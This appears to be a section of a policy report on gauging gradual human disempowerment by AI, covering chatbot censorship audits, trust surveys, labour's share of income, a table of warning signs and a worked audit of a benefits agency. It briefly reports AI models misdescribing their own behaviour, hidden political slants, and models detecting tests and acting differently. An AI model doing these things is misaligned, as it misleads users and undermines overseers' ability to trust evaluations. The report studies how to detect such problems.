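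Every system agreed with the user about pineapple on pizza, which shows that they could all adapt to their users. Their restraint on abortion must therefore come from how their developers trained or instructed them. The developers did not necessarily plan each result, though. Anthropic, for example, is very unlikely to have decided that its model should answer conservatives about a third of the time.

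A model's account of its own behavior may be wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 told the Oversight Board's researchers that it couldn't make protest flyers against any political leader in any country, but it made all five they requested against Trump. Developers' own tests are more reliable but may measure something else. Osmonbekov notes that Anthropic reports a 94% score for even-handedness on a test that prompts Claude to argue opposite sides of an issue. Claude can score well on that test and still treat the kings of Britain and Thailand differently.

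Most auditors also query models through a developer API rather than the consumer app, which can add its own filters. When Pan and Xu tested Ernie Bot by hand, it sometimes told the user to change the subject and then erased the conversation, which their refusal rates don't capture. Some audits therefore understate censorship. Audits of old models may also describe a problem that the company has since fixed or made worse.

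### Rival models and models anyone can alter

Competition lets users avoid some of this by switching models. Someone whose assistant won't write a flyer against Xi can get one from Gemini 3 Flash or Grok, which never refused in the Board's test. Users at least know to try another model when one refuses, but they may not realize they need to when it gives a false answer.

A more thorough remedy is to retrain the many Chinese models that anyone can download. People had made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models by March 2026, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission. The American company CTGT says it can remove the censorship from such models by training a smaller "student" model on a Chinese "teacher". It tested this on 152 pairs of questions, each with one about China and one not, but the test covered only one pairing of teacher and student,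 according to Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*.

In *Exporting Ideologies via AI?*, Ito and Takaguchi (2025) examined Chinese models that Japanese companies had retrained for their own market, and found that some still gave answers that were politically correct by Beijing's standards. A company that wants a model to answer customers or summarise contracts has little reason to ask it about Taiwan, so it may not find and remove the slant. Its customers may then get answers shaped by Chinese censorship, even though no one in Japan chose that.

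## Which warning signs can be observed

Approval from customers or citizens is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Customers may be perfectly happy with a chatbot that has a hidden slant on Taiwan, for example. An informational autocrat manipulates approval itself, so a high rating may mean that he governs well or that his propaganda works. If an observer thinks these equally likely and expects about 80% approval in either case, a poll that finds 80% doesn't help them tell which is true. A poll that finds 30% is cause for concern, because neither a good ruler nor a successful manipulator should score so badly.

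Trust in AI has the same limitation. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports a survey of nine countries in which 75% of people who had used AI to answer factual questions trusted the answers. Trust could be this high because the answers are accurate or because users can't detect the errors. Only 21% said they used AI because it was more reliable than other sources, while 64% said it was faster and easier. The *AI Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026) tracks optimism and trust in more than 30 countries, but these measures of how people feel about AI provide very little evidence of how much influence people have kept.

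It isn't reassuring either that everything runs smoothly, since an economic boom could hide the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

### What a usable sign needs

A warning sign is useful if it changes early enough for people to act, it distinguishes the harmful explanation from the harmless one, and someone other than the controller can measure it.

Many obvious warning signs fail at least one of these tests. A cancelled election is unambiguous and visible to everyone, but it comes too late. Growing use of chatbots appears early and is easy to measure, but we would see it whether chatbots were helping people or weakening them. A company's records of how often users follow its assistant's advice might reveal a problem early, but outsiders can't inspect them.

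Catching a change early also requires a baseline. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that armed forces could lose control in steps too subtle to notice until they have already ceded authority. It suggests forecasting from trends and following the same institutions over time, which both need early measurements for comparison. For example, a tax office that wants to know in 2030 whether its staff have lost skills has to test them before they get used to AI.

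Telling whether a trend is harmful usually takes more than one measurement. For example, few people call a chatbot their main source of news, and a rise in their number would matter much less if they checked what they were told. In *Publishing trends for 2026*, Tobitt (2026) reports that 42% of people who use chatbots for news say they always or often click through to the original source, ranging from 26% in Denmark to 56% in South Korea.

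That 42% will probably fall, and the fall could be a false alarm. People who use chatbots for news today are unusually interested in news. According to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 18% of the heaviest news consumers use chatbots for it, compared with 7% of people who get news once a day. As people with less interest in news start using chatbots for it, the average user will check less even if nobody's habits change. Researchers can rule this out by following the same people from year to year. They also have to allow for people who misremember what they clicked on or give a responsible-sounding answer.

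Survey questions about "news" may be too narrow to give an early warning. In Simon's survey, 38% had used AI to get information in the past week, up from 24% in 2025 and 11% in 2024, and 57% had seen AI-written answers in a search engine. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that 33% of people always or often clicked the links in those search answers, and 28% rarely or never did. How often people click these links is the more useful measure to keep tracking, because it covers people who never chose to use a chatbot.

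### What researchers have proposed to measure

Kulveit and colleagues proposed measures for each of the three systems in which they think people could lose influence.

- For the economy, they would track labour's share of income and AI's share, which they would count separately from both labour and capital. They would also track how many major corporate decisions AI mainly makes, how much money it spends unsupervised, and how wealth divides between AI-heavy industries and those that rely on people.
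- For culture, they would measure how much widely consumed content AI creates, how common and how deep people's relationships with AI are, and how well leading models can move people emotionally or invent ideologies.
- For the state, they would look at the complexity of legislation, as a rough guide to whether people can understand it. They would add AI's role in courts, policymaking and security forces, and whether democratic procedures still change outcomes.

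They would also watch for influence passing from one system to another, for example when companies use AI to lobby governments.

Most of these measures need to be defined before anyone can count them. For example, a chief executive who signs a merger that AI proposed, priced and drafted has formally made the decision. National accounts don't list AI as an earner, so its income appears as its owners' profit. Laws were already getting more complicated before chatbots existed. Kulveit and colleagues recognise part of the problem when they note that many of these systems lack an outside reference point for how well they serve people.

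Labour's share of income is the exception, with decades of official figures. The American share fell to its lowest level in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. In the third quarter it was still 1.6% lower than a year earlier, FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) shows. A broader measure divides pay and benefits by all domestic income. It stood at 49.6% in the third quarter, and Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 could be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. (Neither figure is comparable with the 60% that Kulveit and colleagues cite, which comes from another way of counting.)

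American workers' falling share of income looks like a sign of gradual disempowerment, but AI may have had little to do with it so far. Economists disagree about how much of the long decline comes from weaker bargaining power, automation, and changes in how businesses record income (International Business Times, *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output*, 2026). Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, said that the economy's surprising productivity gains predate AI (Roytburg, *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, 2026). If AI were responsible, the share should fall most in the industries that adopted it most, and only after they did so. Even then, lower pay wouldn't necessarily mean that workers had less leverage. A more direct test is how much production stops when they strike.

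### Attempts at an index, and official monitoring

Oberman has defined a disempowerment index for a single person with an AI adviser. It is

what the person could have achieved alone − what they can expect to achieve as they now behave

and both terms use the goals the person had at the start. Someone who would have got 70% of what they wanted alone, and now gets 80%, scores −10 and has gained from the advice. If they rely on the adviser so much that they can expect only 55%, they score 15. The index has the great merit that it doesn't treat reliance as a harm in itself. But nobody can observe what one particular person would have achieved alone, so in practice researchers would have to compare randomly chosen groups with and without the adviser.

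*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes signs of decline in whole institutions and uses a model to estimate how long it will take for that decline to become irreversible. The model initially assumes that institutions lose 8% of their capacity a year, and is also run with rates from 3% to 15%. One study cited in support found that people who relied on AI lost 10–15% of a skill each *month*. At 10% a month, they would lose about 72% in a year, so the study can hardly justify a figure of 8%. The model's time estimate is an illustration rather than a forecast.

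Other proposals concern the AI systems themselves. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a set of seven indicators that includes scheming, deception, self-preservation and unauthorised acquisition of resources. A country could score zero on all seven and its people could still gradually lose influence, because companies and officials could hand over decisions to AI that did exactly what they asked. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies*, therefore argue for testing institutions. They would check whether citizens' demands still reach an institution, whether anyone can follow how it makes decisions, and whether people can contest the results.

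Governments have begun to commission evidence, but so far it mostly documents how little can be measured. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment for policymakers, has a section on human autonomy that finds no agreed definition of autonomy for people who use AI, little access to records of real use, and few long-term studies. It calls the idea that individual losses of autonomy could add up to a loss for society highly speculative, and finds no established method for detecting such a loss. The *Preliminary Report* (2026) of the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence similarly describes the capacity to evaluate AI as critically underdeveloped. The panel wants evaluators to test the whole deployed system, including its users.

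The *International AI Safety Report* describes a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The warmer models were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely than the originals to make errors such as endorsing a false belief or giving unsafe medical advice, but they scored about as well on standard tests.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) comes closest to regular monitoring. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a survey of nearly 2,500 voters in which 32% of chatbot users, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters, said they had used AI to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. That figure alone doesn't show whether using AI helped or harmed voters, but in an AISI experiment, asking AI improved people's political knowledge about as much as searching the web did. Together, the results are fairly reassuring, at least for assistants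 that nobody has deliberately slanted.

AISI also examined more than 1,000 publicly listed tools that connect AI to financial services. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of the new tools let AI carry out transactions rather than only read and analyse data. This early sign of delegation can be measured without any company's cooperation, but the listings don't show how many people use a tool or what they let it do. Most of AISI's figures also have no earlier figures to compare with because the report is its first public overview, as the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) explains.

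### Ten signs

The table groups ten possible signs by what people would lose. Signs listed without a figure have no regular public data series.

| Loss | What to measure | Data source | Latest reading | Likely false alarm | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Gap between the best informed and the rest, in approval and in awareness of slant | Opinion polls | Almost 8 points on whether the media are free, where they are least free (2006–2017); none for assistants | Educated people want different things | Any pollster free to ask |
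| Beliefs | People whose main news source is an assistant, and how often they open its sources | Surveys, click records | 1%; 42% of chatbot news users always or often click (2026) | Less interested people start using chatbots | Survey firms; companies hold the clicks |
| Beliefs | Unexplained shifts in an assistant's answers after a new owner, law or instruction | Repeated audits | Over half of Grok's answers to 41 questions moved right (May–July 2025) | Routine update | Anyone who kept the old answers |
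| Beliefs | Disempowerment potential | Conversation logs | Severe for beliefs in 1 in 1,300 Claude conversations (December 2025) | New users or subjects, rating errors | The company |
| Ability | How often users catch planted errors | Experiments, workplace tests | People who consulted a chatbot followed 80% of its wrong answers (2026) | Trivial or unfamiliar task | Researchers, employers |
| Ability | Performance without the assistant | Randomised trials, outages | 71% of fraction problems solved, against 77% by people who never had AI (2026) | Lack of recent practice or motivation | Researchers, employers |
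| Leverage | How often officials overrule AI advice | Agency records | None | Better advice | The agency, its auditors |
| Leverage | AI-drafted share of laws and public comments | Disclosure rules, text analysis | None | More citizens able to take part | Parliaments and agencies; outsiders roughly |
| Leverage | Labour's share of income | National accounts | 52.8% in the United States (second quarter of 2026) | Weak bargaining power, accounting changes | Anyone |
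| Leverage | Labour's share of tax revenue | Government budgets | None | New tax law, stock market boom | Anyone, with some calculation |

If the gap in opinion between the best informed and everyone else closes, that could be a good or a bad sign. In Guriev and Treisman's data, educated people in autocracies approved of their leaders less than other citizens did. If that gap closed, it might be good news, because the public had learned what the elite knew. It might also mean that economists and journalists had started relying on the same AI assistant as everybody else and were no longer better informed. To tell these apart, pollsters would have to ask both groups about facts that can be checked independently, such as whether hospital waiting times have risen, and see whether both answer correctly.

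Shifts in an assistant's answers do best on all three tests. A university could put the same few hundred questions to every major assistant each week and date any change to within days. A routine update will usually change answers on many subjects. If only the answers about one government or one company's owner change, in the week that a new law takes effect or the company is sold, that would suggest someone changed them deliberately. The evidence would still be circumstantial unless the company published its instructions to the assistant.

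The best way to test whether people still judge what they read is to plant errors in it and see whether they correct them. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with help from AI. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. People may therefore leave planted errors uncorrected because the task is tedious, so testers should use work that people have a reason to get right. The report also mentions "reliance drills", which organisations can use to check whether staff depend too heavily on AI.

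During an outage, researchers can see how people manage without an AI assistant, and they don't need the company's help to do it. AISI found that when the companion app Character.AI went down one day in June, its users' forum on Reddit received over 30 times its usual number of posts per hour. Many people described anxiety, poor sleep or neglected responsibilities. The distress of these keen users shows attachment more than lost ability. But a hospital or council that recorded its error rates and delays during an outage would learn something about its own dependence on AI.

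Public comments are harder to interpret. After the 2020 American election, activists sent so many requests for records that Maricopa County in Arizona had to move staff away from running elections. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that AI makes this kind of flooding almost free. But AI also helps people who struggle with formal English object to a new road. An agency can tell which is happening by contacting a random sample of the people named on the comments. If most of them recognise the comment and stand by it, AI has helped more people take part.

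### From data to a decision: a worked example

In a hypothetical example, a benefits agency uses AI to recommend a decision on each claim, and an official has the final say. Officials overrule 8% of the recommendations in the first year and 2% in the third. The drop could mean that the AI makes fewer mistakes or that officials have stopped looking for them, and the agency's own records can't show which.

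The national audit office randomly selects 1,000 claims from each year and has experienced assessors decide them without seeing the AI's recommendation. Suppose, for simplicity, that officials overruled only wrong recommendations.

| | First year | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommendations that were wrong | 10% | 5% |
| Recommendations that officials overruled | 8% | 2% |
| Share of the AI's errors that officials caught | 80% | 40% |
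| Wrong decisions per 100,000 claims | 2,000 | 3,000 |

The AI makes half as many mistakes as it used to, but more claimants get the wrong decision. If officials still caught 80% of errors, a 2% overruling rate would mean that the AI was wrong on only 2.5% of claims. The auditors found that it was wrong on 5% of the 1,000 claims they sampled. The true rate is very likely between 3.8% and 6.5%, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap.

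Each year, the auditors slipped 200 fictitious claims with errors of the same difficulty into the officials' queue, in case the AI stopped making obvious mistakes and left only subtle ones that the most careful official would miss. Officials caught 160 of the planted errors (80%) in the first year and 100 (50%) in the third. Because these errors were equally difficult each year, the fall can't be due to subtler mistakes, so officials are catching less.

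The officials may have missed the errors because they have lost the skill or because they are short of time. To find out, the auditors give a random group of officials another set of planted errors and twice as long to review each claim. This group catches 78%, so the officials can still do the job when they have enough time. The agency had raised their workload because the AI seemed so reliable.

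Before the tests began, the agency and the auditors agreed that the agency would have to act if officials caught fewer than 70% of the planted errors. The agency kept the AI but reduced the officials' workload and had them decide one claim in ten before seeing the AI's recommendation, so that they stayed in practice. If officials with extra time had still caught only half the errors, the right response would have been to retrain them and give the AI a smaller role until the retraining worked.

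### Gaming, company data and thresholds

Once people know which measure matters, they can improve it without changing the behavior it is meant to reflect. An agency under pressure to show that its officials think for themselves could have them overrule a few trivial recommendations every week. A company could train its assistant on an auditor's published questions. Models can sometimes distort test results without anyone's help. AISI reviewed more than 2,700 records of its own tests and found a few cases in which a model detected that it was being tested and behaved differently.

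Auditors can make these measures harder to game by keeping some questions secret and replacing them regularly. Measuring the same thing in two ways also helps. An agency that inflates its overruling rate will still do badly on tests with planted errors, which are hard to fake because the officials have to find the errors.

Companies hold much of the most useful data, including what people ask, which sources they open and what hidden instructions the assistant follows. Anthropic's log study exists because the company chose to let researchers conduct and publish it. A company that publishes a worrying rate of disempowerment potential looks worse than a competitor that never measured it, which discourages every company from measuring. Requiring every large developer to report the same few rates would remove that disadvantage. Independent researchers would also need enough access to check the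 ratings, since a company that designs its own measure can choose a flattering one.

Even with good data, we wouldn't know how much loss of influence is too much. Kulveit and colleagues list tipping points, beyond which people could no longer recover their influence, as an open research question. AI companies have set thresholds for some dangers in their safety frameworks. In the *International AI Safety Report*'s comparison of these frameworks, those of Google, NVIDIA and the Emirati company G42 cover manipulation, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's do not. The frameworks mainly concern what a model can do, whereas gradual disempowerment depends on what people and institutions have stopped doing. They also rarely state an acceptable level of risk as a number, unlike the rules for aviation or nuclear power.

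A threshold can trigger a closer look even when the tipping point is unknown. The 70% threshold in the worked example has no scientific basis, but the agency committed to acting on it before anyone knew the result. Without such a commitment, an agency that likes its AI system can keep finding reasons to wait for another year of data. The *International AI Safety Report* calls the general problem an evidence dilemma. Governments that act early may adopt useless or harmful policies, but waiting may leave people unprotected.

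### What the signs would justify

Signs of distorted beliefs mostly justify openness. If an assistant's answers shift without explanation, regulators could require the company to publish its instructions and keep old versions for comparison. Schools and public broadcasters could avoid depending on a single supplier. Such signs would not justify letting a government decide what the answers should be, since that would give the government the kind of control people feared. However, a deliberate and hidden slant could reasonably lead to penalties under rules like those for undisclosed political advertising.

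If people are losing ability, the remedy is practice, but only of the skills they need to notice errors or manage without the system. A clinic could have its endoscopists do some examinations without AI, and a school could use a version of the AI that gives hints instead of answers. But people have a good reason to use AI, which is that it saves effort, and making them work without it takes away some of that benefit.

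Loss of leverage is the hardest to reverse, so it justifies acting on weaker evidence. For example, a tax office can keep a few dozen people who can assess returns by hand, long before anyone has proved it will need them. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, and taxing AI revenue to support people's incomes and their participation in important sectors. They regard limits on AI mainly as stopgaps, because companies and countries will try harder to get around them as they become more expensive.

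On present knowledge, a record low in labour's share of income justifies finding out which industries are responsible, but the more expensive of these measures need better evidence. The case for them would be much stronger if labour's share were falling fastest where firms had adopted AI, strikes there no longer stopped production, and the government was collecting a smaller share of its revenue from wages.
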